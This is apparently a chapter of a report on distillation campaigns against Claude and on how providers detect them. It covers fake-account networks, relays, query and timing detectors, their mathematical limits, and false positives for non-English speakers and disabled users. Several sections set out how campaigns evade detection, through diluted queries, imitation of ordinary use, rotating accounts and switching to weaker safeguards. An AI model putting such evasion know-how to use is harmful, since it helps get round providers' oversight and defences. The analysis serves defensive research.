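In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its reply, or one turn. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used proxy services, which resell access through networks of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

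A single request from such a campaign can look harmless. In Anthropic's example, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning in full. The request became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Later accusations involved much more traffic. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 accounts for nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

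The September report also accuses Moonshot of running a relay. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its own model, Kimi, but the company allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. It showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of them for training.

The table compares these campaigns with the example chatbot from earlier sections, where the median account sends 10 messages a day.

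| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day | Ordinary accounts at least as busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 | About 40 in 10 million |
| Alibaba, April to June | 25,000 | 29 million | 19, if spread over two months | About 25% |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 | About 40% |
| Moonshot relay, ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 | About 70% |

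A cap of 220 messages a day would stop each of Alibaba's accounts about a quarter of the way through its peak-day work, while interrupting only one ordinary account in 1,000. The relay's accounts would never reach that cap. The chatbot's operator would have to set the cap below six to affect the relay at all, and that would cut off about 70 percent of ordinary accounts each day. Even at five requests a day, the relay could do the same work with 6,000 accounts instead of 5,380.

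Even Alibaba's campaign could adapt to a cap of 220 by spreading its peak traffic across about 13,600 accounts, fewer than the largest proxy network already had. On an API, where a business may send 860 requests in a minute, volume might not have exposed the campaign at all. But Anthropic reports that Alibaba added the same prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, which gave the accounts a conspicuous feature in common.

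Chinese officials reject such allegations. The day before Anthropic published its September report, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a US government advisory on the subject. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the allegations were meant to hold back China's technology.

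These replies mostly defend distillation as a practice, while Anthropic objects to fake accounts and covert collection. Outsiders can't easily check who controlled the accounts because Anthropic holds the logs, although it says other companies saw the same activity in some cases.

### Searching for groups of accounts

When no single account stands out, a provider can look for accounts that are unusual as a group. Khilar tested this in the same October 2026 study that found the maximum mean discrepancy detector raised too many false alarms. The study assumes that payment details and network addresses reveal nothing, so the provider can use only the text of the queries.

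Khilar designed the detectors using 56 weeks of WildChat conversations. In each simulated campaign, 50 accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones, and each sent as many queries as a typical account did that week. This came to about 33 queries, or just under five a day, close to the rate of Moonshot's relay.

1. Convert every query into an embedding, and summarize each account by the subjects it keeps returning to.
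2. Compare the summary with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks, so that an account doesn't look unusual just for asking about a popular subject.
3. Find the group of accounts that depart from ordinary traffic in the most similar way.
4. Score that group, and raise an alarm if it scores higher than nearly all the top groups from past weeks without a campaign.

The comparison in the last step is necessary because some group will be the most unusual in any given week, even if it is only a class working on the same assignment. A campaign can be detected only if it is more unusual than the most unusual group of ordinary users.

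Khilar's first detector was sensitive to how far each account departed from ordinary traffic, and mixing in ordinary queries defeated it. For example, a campaign account might depart by 6 units toward mathematics, while a chess enthusiast departs by 5 toward chess. If half of the campaign's queries become ordinary ones, its account's departure shrinks to about 3, and the chess enthusiast looks more unusual. But the account still leans toward mathematics, as do the campaign's other 49 accounts. Khilar's best detector therefore ignores the size of each departure and compares only the directions.

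Khilar revised the detectors after seeing how they performed on the original weeks, so the results from those weeks were probably too favorable. Khilar then froze every setting, wrote down 13 predictions and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks. The plain campaign in the table sent problems from a public mathematics dataset. The closest imitation used only queries that real users had written, but with more mathematics than usual.

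| Detector | Plain campaign | Half ordinary queries | Closest imitation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 86% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Direction only | 100% | 57% | 4% | 1.9% |
| Direction only, checking several groups | 97% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Counts of queries by topic | 61% | 37% | 10% | 1.5% |

The direction-only detector caught between 50 and 96 percent of the diluted campaigns, depending on the campaign, the embedding model and the number of accounts. The version that checks several groups caught about 40 percent of them in the original weeks but none in the new weeks, which shows why the second test was needed.

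A false alarm rate of 1.9 percent would mean about one false alarm a year for a provider that tests weekly. But seventeen weeks are too few to be sure of that rate, because a detector that gave false alarms in 16 percent of weeks would still have about a one-in-20 chance of giving none in 17 independent weeks.

The campaigns were also very large, making up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in most tests. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5 percent or less, no detector was sensitive without raising too many false alarms. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would be only 0.05 percent of the example chatbot's 10 million. In Khilar's larger populations, the first detector picked the wrong group of accounts to score. The campaign's accounts would still have scored above the threshold if it had picked them.

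Legitimate work can also trigger an alarm. Khilar simulated a team that used ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics problems, as developers do when they compare models. The direction-only detector flagged the team every time, and the other two group detectors flagged it 87 and 97 percent of the time. All three respond to accounts that turn to the same subject together, whatever the reason.

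### The limits of detecting imitation

Some imitation is impossible to detect reliably from queries. Suppose that in some weeks a group of ordinary accounts sends queries statistically identical to the campaign's. Let *p* be the probability that such a group appears in a given week, *a* the detector's false alarm rate, and *D* its detection rate.

The detector can't distinguish the two groups, so when the ordinary group appears, the detector raises an alarm with probability *D*. Those alarms are false, and they occur in a share *pD* of all weeks. The total false alarm rate must be at least that high, which means that *pD* ≤ *a*, or

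D ≤ a/p.

If a class of students resembles the campaign every other week, *p* is 0.5, and a detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate can catch the campaign at most 2 percent of the time. If the class resembles the campaign one week in 20, the maximum is 20 percent. The provider can raise the maximum by accepting more false alarms, but it would then flag the students as well.

A relay may be the extreme case. If each of its accounts sends the same mix of queries as an ordinary customer, a matching group is always present, so *p* is 1 and the detection rate can't exceed the false alarm rate. Khilar notes that real relays may imitate customers less perfectly. For example, one account might jump between several customers' conversations, or the operator might forward only the most valuable requests. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so nobody has yet shown how much such flaws would help a provider.

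If the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary use, the provider can accumulate evidence from week to week. The best possible test takes about ln(1/*a*)/*d* weeks on average to detect the campaign, where *a* is the false alarm rate and *d* measures how much evidence a typical week adds. When weekly scores follow a bell curve and the campaign raises them by *s* standard deviations, *d* is *s*²/2. The next table uses a false alarm rate of 1 percent, so ln(1/*a*) is 4.6.

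| Increase in the weekly score | Evidence per week, d | Average time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2 | 2.3 weeks |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 weeks |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 37 weeks |

Halving the difference quadruples the time. A campaign that takes 37 weeks to detect may be over long before then.

The same reasoning limits how much a careful campaign can collect. Let *u* be the share of ordinary queries that would be useful to it, and *n* the number of queries it sends. Even an exact imitation of ordinary use would include about *un* useful queries. Beyond those, the campaign can add only about

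√(2u(1 − u)n ln(1/a))

before a provider that is watching the right accounts would be likely to notice. In Khilar's setting, the useful queries were about mathematics, which made up 1.48 percent of ordinary use, and the campaign sent 1,640 queries a week. Over twelve weeks, *n* is 19,680. Ordinary use would include about 291 useful queries, and with *a* at 1 percent the formula allows about 51 more.

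To avoid detection, an adversary has to keep the number of extra queries within chance variation. The number of useful queries in a random sample of 19,680 has a standard deviation of about 17, so 51 extra queries is about three standard deviations. Chance variation grows with the square root of the sample size, so a campaign four times as large could include only twice as many extra queries.

This limit is much less reassuring when the campaign wants something that ordinary customers also want. Anthropic says that the campaigns against Claude targeted programming and reasoning, which are common uses among its legitimate customers. If 30 percent of ordinary requests were useful to the campaign, it would get about 5,900 useful requests in twelve weeks by imitating ordinary use exactly, and the formula would allow only about 195 more. The campaign also has more room than the formula suggests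 if the provider doesn't know which accounts to watch.

### What imitation costs

Queries that look ordinary may teach a model little of what its developer wants it to learn. To measure this, Khilar trained a very small language model on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on school mathematics problems. The model initially scored 3.5 percent. Its gains after 3,000 queries were as follows.

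| Campaign | Gain, percentage points | Share of the plain campaign's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half ordinary queries | 7.6 | 73% |
| Rewritten to sound like users | 4.4 | 42% |
| Closest imitation | 2.2 | 21% |

Only the last two campaigns escaped every detector, and they kept at most 42 percent of the gain. For the rewritten campaign, a language model rewrote the problems in the style of WildChat users, but only 7.9 percent of the results passed as real messages, so the campaign was short of convincing material.

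The experiment used one small model and a test of 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers. Khilar also got a different result with a model that already had the skill and mainly needed to learn the format of the answers. That model gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900. Queries that imitated ordinary use worked just as well. The companies that Anthropic accuses already have capable models, and it isn't clear which result is closer to their situation.

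A relay avoids running short of convincing queries because its customers keep writing new ones. Its operator can't choose what they ask, but customers who use an AI model for programming will supply many of the requests a rival wants.

Detection can also come too late to prevent much of the gain. The small model gained 8.8 points from the 1,640 queries that a plain campaign sent in its first week, more than half of the 15.9 points it gained from 10,000. When Khilar held the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, the first detector typically needed three weeks to catch a plain campaign, and by then the gain was 12.7 points. Weekly monitoring is too slow for a rival that can learn most of what it wants in a few days.

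### Links through payment, devices and timing

Imitating ordinary queries doesn't hide how someone paid for an account or where its requests came from. In February, Anthropic said it had linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and had traced them to particular researchers through request metadata. It attributed Moonshot's campaign similarly, although that campaign was harder to recognize because it used hundreds of accounts of different types.

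Such links can reveal a campaign whose queries are ordinary, but a determined operator can try to remove them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a group of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned that group, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second one. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a proxy network instead of banning its accounts one by one.

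Knowing some of a campaign's accounts can help find the rest. In the weeks Khilar used for development, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts that the first detector flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. When Khilar supplied 30 percent of the accounts, as shared payment details might reveal, a search for others leaning in the same direction recovered 96 to 100 percent of them. That search had the advantage of being given the campaign's size, and Khilar set its threshold in hindsight.

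In a November study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) does something similar with the times at which requests arrive and answers finish. The software behind a campaign usually has a limited number of workers. Each worker sends a request, waits for the answer, then sends another, perhaps through a different account. If eight workers share 40 accounts, no more than eight accounts are busy at once, whereas independent customers share no such limit.

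A simple measure of this is the variance of the number of busy accounts, divided by the sum of the variances for the individual accounts. The ratio is about 1 for independent customers. If workers are busy a share *w* of the time and pick among *M* accounts at random, it is

R = (1 − w)/(1 − w/M).

If workers are busy 80 percent of the time and share 40 accounts, the variance of the accounts' total activity is 0.2/0.98, or about a fifth, of what it would be with independent customers.

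Khilar tested the method on three hours of real traffic from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models, after adding simulated campaigns. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the other active accounts by how well their timing fit the campaign. Within 20 minutes, it ranked a random campaign account above a random unrelated one at least 94 percent of the time for several common ways of dividing work among accounts.

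Even a good ranking can produce many false matches when most accounts are unrelated to the campaign. In an earlier test with 703 accounts, Khilar selected the top-ranked accounts for each campaign, as many as were still to be found. Between 29 and 72 percent of the selected accounts belonged to the campaign, depending on how it shared its work.

The test also included a legitimate company that divided one queue of work among ten accounts. The figure there was 100 percent, higher than for any campaign, and Khilar's classifier put the company in the same category as a campaign. Timing can show that the same software controls several accounts, but not what the software is for. Khilar therefore recommends using the method only after other evidence has pointed to distillation, and leaving the final decision to a person.

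In one hour of the real traffic, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests. Random assignment would have produced counts from about 160 to 215, so a program was almost certainly rotating through the accounts. Khilar couldn't tell who ran it or whether it was legitimate. If there are ten harmless groups like this for every campaign, a provider that relies only on evidence of shared software will be right only 9 percent of the time.

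Timing tests have a limit like the one for queries. If each account runs independently, a campaign can look exactly like a collection of honest customers with overnight jobs, and no timing test can separate them. But hiding this way can slow the campaign down. When rate limits were tight and the campaign could run only a few workers, it kept 55 to 61 percent of its normal speed using the best method of escaping every timing test. Under loose limits, it lost almost no speed. A strict rate limit can therefore slow a careful campaign even if no account exceeds it, though it also slows honest customers with overnight jobs.

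A provider can also experiment by slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the provider randomized the times, it can calculate how often chance alone would produce the same pattern, without relying on a baseline that may be out of date. In Khilar's simulations, the experiment caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged legitimate teams with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time. Running it in full took twelve weeks.

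### Anthropic's reported results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that the company's newer defenses cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

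Two hours is a great improvement on a weekly test because Alibaba's campaign, at its peak rate, would have collected about 250,000 exchanges in that time, compared with 21 million in a week. The classifier's task is also easier than that of Khilar's detectors, because a request designed to make Claude reveal its reasoning differs in content from most ordinary requests, even when it is surrounded by harmless ones.

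As with other monitors, the effect of a 0.1 percent false positive rate depends on whether it is a share of requests or of accounts. If it is a share of requests, an honest customer who sends 1,000 a day could have one blocked each day. A 0.1 percent rate across accounts could mean 10,000 wrongly flagged accounts on the example chatbot. The false positive rate is separate from Anthropic's detection rate.

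The reported reduction could also miss some distillation. It refers to the number of "reasoning tokens" that distillers extracted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A relay that collected only Claude's final answers, or a campaign that Anthropic never discovered, would not affect that number much.

Other defenses don't depend on recognizing the abuser. Customers see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, which makes each collected answer less useful to a rival. In Anthropic's test, reported by 许, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. A rival can't avoid the summaries by imitating ordinary users, who receive them too. But the second score suggests that the summaries may still be worth collecting.

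Strong safeguards on one model can also lead adversaries to switch to another. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, whose safeguards had made the results worse. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

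## Legitimate users outside the ordinary range

A limit that flags 1 percent of legitimate users overall may flag a much larger share of those who write in Khmer, dictate their messages or share an internet connection with a whole dormitory. When these groups are small, their higher false positive rates barely change the overall rate, so the problem is hard to detect from that figure alone.

### How a shared limit affects groups differently

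Suppose that daily token use on a chatbot is log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. The provider caps use at the 99th percentile of its English-speaking majority, which is 2.33 standard deviations above their average on that scale. Speakers of another language have the same conversations but need three times as many tokens for the same text. Their average on the log scale is therefore higher by ln(3), or 1.10. The cap is only 1.23 standard deviations above that average, and about 11 percent of them exceed it.

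More generally, the share of a group that exceeds the cap is

share = 1 − Φ(z − ln(m)/σ)

- *m* is the group's token use as a multiple of the majority's.
- *z* is the distance from the majority's average to the cap, in standard deviations.
- *σ* is the standard deviation on the log scale.
- Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*.

Setting the cap at the 99th percentile of all users doesn't help much. If speakers of the second language hold 5 percent of 10 million accounts, that cap flags about 0.6 percent of the other accounts and 8 percent of theirs, so they receive about 40,000 of the 100,000 false alarms.

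A higher threshold flags fewer people in both groups but increases the ratio between their flag rates. A cap at the majority's 99.9th percentile flags 2.3 percent of the minority, 23 times the majority's rate. At the 99.99th percentile, the minority's rate is 44 times the majority's. The gap is smaller on products where use varies widely. With the spread OpenAI reported for coding messages, a cap at the majority's 99th percentile would flag 4.6 percent of the minority instead of 11 percent.

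*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes a similar argument about systems that watch some groups more than others. If the same threshold applies to every group, unequal exposure guarantees unequal false positive rates, and a small difference in exposure can produce a far larger difference in false alerts. The paper therefore recommends measuring each group's exposure as well as the overall number of false alerts.

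### Languages that need more tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, learns common words and word parts from a large collection of text. If that collection is mostly English, the tokenizer turns many English words into single tokens but splits words in other languages into pieces. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared how 17 tokenizers split translations of the same 2,000 sentences. ChatGPT's tokenizer at the time needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic, and 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar in which one word for "you" took nine tokens.

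In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found ratios of up to five for languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian. When they trained tokenizers on equal amounts of the same content in different scripts, the differences shrank but didn't disappear, so a shortage of training text explains only part of the gap.

Newer tokenizers have helped some languages much more than others. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 tokenizers on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The ratio for Hindi fell from 5.4 to 1.5, but Amharic's fell only from 10.0 to 6.8. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured seven current tokenizers on translated news. The next table applies the formula above to Serval's ratios for two of them, using a cap that 1 percent of English users exceed.

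| Language | Tokens relative to English, OpenAI | Users over the cap | Tokens relative to English, Qwen3 | Users over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.8% | 1.03 | 1.1% |
| French | 1.36 | 2.2% | 1.56 | 3.0% |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 3.2% | 4.56 | 21% |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 5.5% | 2.34 | 7.0% |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 12.5% | 6.27 | 31% |

Across 124 translations, the median ratio was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The same cap would affect about 4 to 6 percent of people writing in a language with a ratio in that range.

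Câmara and Serval both have companies developing their own tokenizers, which gives them a reason to emphasize the problem, but most of the tokenizers they tested are public, so anyone can repeat the counts. The ratios also depend on the text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) used programming lessons and found a ratio of 2.4 for Yoruba with OpenAI's newer tokenizer, while Câmara's legal text gave 3.1. On that tokenizer, Yoruba had the highest ratio of the languages in Roy, Roy and Patel's audit, even though it uses the Latin alphabet.

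A token limit doesn't transfer well between providers either. Serval found that Claude's newest tokenizer split the English news text into 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the others. A company that switched to Claude and kept its old token limit would be allowing its English-speaking customers over a third less text.

Limits on conversation length have the same effect. Serval simulated a task in which each turn adds text that takes 5,000 tokens in English. Google's tokenizer needs 1.41 times as many tokens for the same text in French, so a French conversation reaches a 128,000-token limit at turn 19 and an English one at turn 26.

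The percentages in the table are based on the assumption that people have equally long conversations in every language. Some bilingual users probably switch to English, which would reduce the difference. Others may need more turns. Ahia and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to be less useful in languages that needed many tokens, partly because there was less room for examples in the prompt. A user who gets a poor answer may well ask again. People writing in a second language may also have to rephrase questions the model misunderstood.

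Even a modest effect of this kind would matter. If one group needed 30 percent more turns to do the same work, a cap that flagged 1 percent of other users would flag about 2 percent of that group. A provider could check its own logs for the effect by comparing how often users writing in each language reword a question.

### Second-language writing and AI-text detectors

Some anomaly detectors also analyze writing style, and they may treat second-language writing as unusual. The best-known evidence comes from a different kind of tool, which classifies text as written by a person or an AI. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven such detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students wrote for an English exam and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61 percent of the Chinese students' essays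 as AI-written, compared with 5 percent of the Americans'. About a fifth of the exam essays were mislabeled by all seven detectors.

Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word in a text. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does writing that relies on a small vocabulary. When they had ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the Chinese students' essays, the detectors made far fewer mistakes. Simplifying the American essays led to more mistakes.

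The two groups also differed in age and in the type of essay they wrote, so the experiment can't attribute the whole gap to language. Later work suggests that the bias depends heavily on the detector and the setting:

- **Text length.** After the study appeared, the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*.
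- **The language.** Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three kinds of detector. Non-native Czech essays were actually harder for a model to predict, probably because grammatical errors outweighed the effect of a small vocabulary. On the original English essays, their measurements agreed with those of Liang and colleagues.
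- **The detector.** Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Professional editing by native speakers raised one detector's rate from 25 to 32 percent but lowered another's from 17 to 8 percent.

Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native writers, so their results don't measure bias against non-native ones. The detectors that flagged nearly everything probably had thresholds unsuited to academic writing. Similarly, a simple detector that Al Ali and colleagues trained mostly on news flagged 80 percent of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. It flagged only 6 percent of school essays by native writers and 9 percent of those by non-native writers, a difference that could be due to chance.

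These numbers don't apply to usage limits, because a message cap doesn't depend on wording and a provider looking for abuse has no reason to object to text that resembles an AI's. But the same mechanism could affect a detector that treats repetitive sentence structure as a sign of a script. A person with limited English may ask every question in the same few patterns because those are the ones they know.

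Short prompts make the problem harder. The average user message in WildChat is only a little over 200 words, and a few very long messages inflate that average. Most messages are therefore well below the length at which Turnitin said the gap disappeared.

### Disability and assistive technology

People with disabilities often use software that changes how their input looks to a server.

| Tool | What it does | How the traffic may look |
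|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Turns speech into text | Long messages arrive all at once, and the user resends messages after a recognition error |
| Screen reader | Reads the page aloud and works from the keyboard | No mouse movement, and long pauses while the user listens |
| Switch access | Highlights letters or commands in turn until the user presses a button | Very slow input with evenly spaced timing |
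| Communication aid | Offers stored phrases and predicted words | The same wording in many messages |
| Personal scripts | Repeat steps that the user finds difficult | Regular requests, sometimes through the API |

Several of these patterns resemble those of the simulated distillation accounts described earlier. Legitimate users can also exceed volume limits. If a blind person's software sends every image on a web page to a model for description, and each page has six images, then 40 pages produce 240 requests. An afternoon of ordinary browsing could exceed the example chatbot's cap of 220 messages a day.

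Websites often respond to suspected bots with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A picture of distorted letters is useless to someone who can't see it, an audio version doesn't help someone who is also deaf, and a time limit can run out before someone who controls their computer with a switch can finish. So the people whose tools make them look automated may have the most trouble passing the test.

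These harms are plausible given how the tools work, but we can't infer from them how many disabled people an AI provider wrongly flags. Chambers and Kelley measured the false positive rate for one group, though they also studied an AI-text detector. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent of posts from general forums. When they compared only the first 300 words of longer posts, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent.

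The difference is statistically significant but small, and forum membership only roughly indicates who is autistic. Some posts may also be AI-written, since the collection runs to 2024. Other disabilities can have larger effects. Using a switch, for example, changes a person's timing much more than autism seems to change the measured features of a person's writing.

A detector can have a low overall false positive rate and still flag every legitimate user in a small group. If one user in 1,000 relies on a particular tool, flagging all of these users would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

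### Evaluators, shared addresses and people in crisis

Some legitimate work looks like abuse because it involves much the same requests. Researchers who compare models send them standard sets of problems, as distillers do, and can therefore set off group detectors like Khilar's. Security testers ask how attacks work, and Reflection AI's probe raised far more false alarms on cybersecurity questions than on ordinary coding questions.

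People who share an internet address can together exceed a limit even if none of them uses the service heavily. The example chatbot's accounts send an average of about 16.5 messages a day, so if the operator applied its cap of 220 to each address, 14 average users would exceed it. A public library or student residence could reach the cap before noon, and the cap would then block even people there who had sent nothing.

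A false positive can be unusually harmful to a person in crisis. Someone in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, and a turn cap could end the conversation just as they disclose a plan to hurt themselves. Such cases also affect the best threshold, which is calculated as if every false positive did equal harm. Suppose that one in 1,000 wrongly flagged users is in crisis, and that interrupting them does 1,000 times as much harm as interrupting anyone else. The average harm from a false positive then roughly doubles. If missing an abuser was 100 times as harmful as a false positive before this adjustment, the best threshold rises from 211 messages to about 260.

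But that change would do little for someone who sends 300 messages in a night. A provider can protect such people better with a gentler response than cutting them off.

### Simulated heavy users

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, tested a detector on several kinds of heavy user. The detector looks for people who are copying a model, and gives each question a score:

- Every question starts at 0.20.
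- A question of eight tokens or more adds 0.15.
- Words such as "define", "explain" or "which" add another 0.15.
- Each question in the session adds 0.0014 to the scores that follow, up to a total of 0.35.

If the score exceeds 0.60, the system ends the answer with a true but useless remark about an obsolete or obscure topic. Dai and Dong hope that a program that follows up on every new term will waste its queries on these topics.

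They simulated four types of legitimate heavy user. The table gives the score that 95 percent of each type's questions stayed below.

| Simulated user | Questions per session | 95th percentile of score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student asking for definitions | 50 | 0.52 | 0% |
| Researcher asking long technical questions | 50 | 0.53 | 0% |
| Technical support worker | 80 | 0.55 | 0% |
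| Student preparing for an exam | 100 | 0.57 | 0% |

Dai and Dong also argue that no legitimate user could cross the threshold in a session of 50 questions, because the highest possible score at that point is 0.57. But the score keeps rising in longer sessions. By their formula, a question of eight tokens that contains "explain" crosses the threshold from about the 71st question on, and after about 178 questions, any question of eight tokens does. Two of the four simulated users have sessions longer than 71 questions, and they stayed below the threshold only because their later questions didn't combine all the signals. A real student who pastes in multiple-choice questions beginning "Which of the following" would probably cross it in a session that long.

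Some of the reported results don't fit the formula. Its maximum is 0.85, yet the average score reported for attackers is 0.86. The paper also reports that the system detected attackers after five questions, when the score could be at most about 0.51. The actual detector may therefore differ from the published one. In a separate test, none of 500 simulated ordinary sessions crossed the threshold, but even if those sessions were perfectly realistic, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.6 percent.

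A false positive is mild compared with a suspension. Still, a medical student could get remarks about outdated medicine alongside correct answers and not know which to study. The eight-token rule also affects languages differently, since a three- or four-word question could reach eight tokens in Khmer.

### When rare isn't harmful

An outlier detector finds rare behavior, and its operator hopes that rare behavior is risky. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) points out that mainstream behavior may just be the behavior of the majority, so minorities can stand out for reasons unrelated to risk. In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) demonstrated this with simulated data by changing only the relative sizes of two groups. As one group became smaller, its outlier scores rose and the detector flagged a larger share of it.

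*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) suggests further causes, based on a detector that learns to compress photographs of faces and flags those it compresses badly. The detector compresses photographs of a small group badly because most of its capacity is used for common faces. It also compresses photographs badly when a group varies a lot in some irrelevant way, such as by wearing many styles of hat. On an AI service, differences in how people enter text could have the same effect, since they are wide among disabled users but have no bearing on whether someone is abusing the model.

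Shekhar and colleagues designed a detector to flag the same share of each group. Flagging people at random could also produce equal shares, so the detector also tries to preserve the order in which an ordinary detector ranks the people within each group, from most to least suspicious. It uses group membership during training but doesn't need it when making decisions. On several datasets, it detected outliers about as well as ordinary detectors. However, if the ordinary detector ranks a legitimate switch user as more suspicious than an abuser who also uses a switch, the fairer detector will repeat that mistake.

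Flagging equal shares of each group is a reasonable goal when abuse is rare, because nearly everyone in each group is legitimate and the flag rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. It is a worse goal if one group contains much more abuse. Suppose 0.1 percent of one group and 0.01 percent of another are abusive, and a detector catches 60 percent of abusers and flags 0.1 percent of legitimate users in both. A flag is then correct 38 percent of the time in the first group but only 6 percent in the second. The provider can't equalize the false positive rate, the detection rate and precision all at once, so it has to decide which matters most. The false positive rate probably matters most for legitimate users, since it is their chance of being wrongly flagged.

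### Measuring false positives by group

AI providers' published false positive rates give little information about particular groups of users. Anthropic reports a single rate for its distillation classifier. The rates for Reflection AI's probe are broken down by type of work, which is more informative, but not by users' language or disability.

Language is the easiest characteristic to check because the provider already has the text. It can calculate the share of accounts over each limit by language, then investigate a sample of those accounts. Small groups are harder to check because they may have too few users to test. By the formula Gao used for monitors, a provider needs at least 299 legitimate users from a group to be 95 percent confident that a threshold flags no more than 1 percent of them, and about ten times as many for a target of 0.1 percent. A provider that knows of only 300 customers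 who use switches can't confirm the stricter target.

Many companies don't know their users' race or disability, and collecting this information creates risks. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn method for measuring differences by race without storing a label for each person. Only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members had reported their race or ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates the probability of each group from surnames and locations. One team holds these estimates and another holds the results to be tested. The teams combine their data in encrypted form, see only the totals, and delete the individual data afterward.

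A person with a 70 percent probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. Applied to false flags, the method would estimate a group's rate as

rate = Σ(pᵢfᵢ) / Σpᵢ,

where the sums cover legitimate users, *p*ᵢ is the probability that user *i* belongs to the group, and *f*ᵢ is 1 if the system flagged that user and 0 otherwise.

When group membership is uncertain, estimated false positive rates can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have true false positive rates of 5 and 1 percent, and each person is assigned a 70 percent chance of belonging to one group and a 30 percent chance of belonging to the other. Even if those probabilities are accurate, the formula estimates the rates at 3.3 and 2.7 percent.

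LinkedIn uses its method on systems that rank people and content, not on abuse limits. A chatbot provider might lack reliable names and locations, and it can't tell from a surname whether someone uses a screen reader. For disability, a voluntary survey or paid testing with disabled users would probably be more practical.

### Changing what the limit counts

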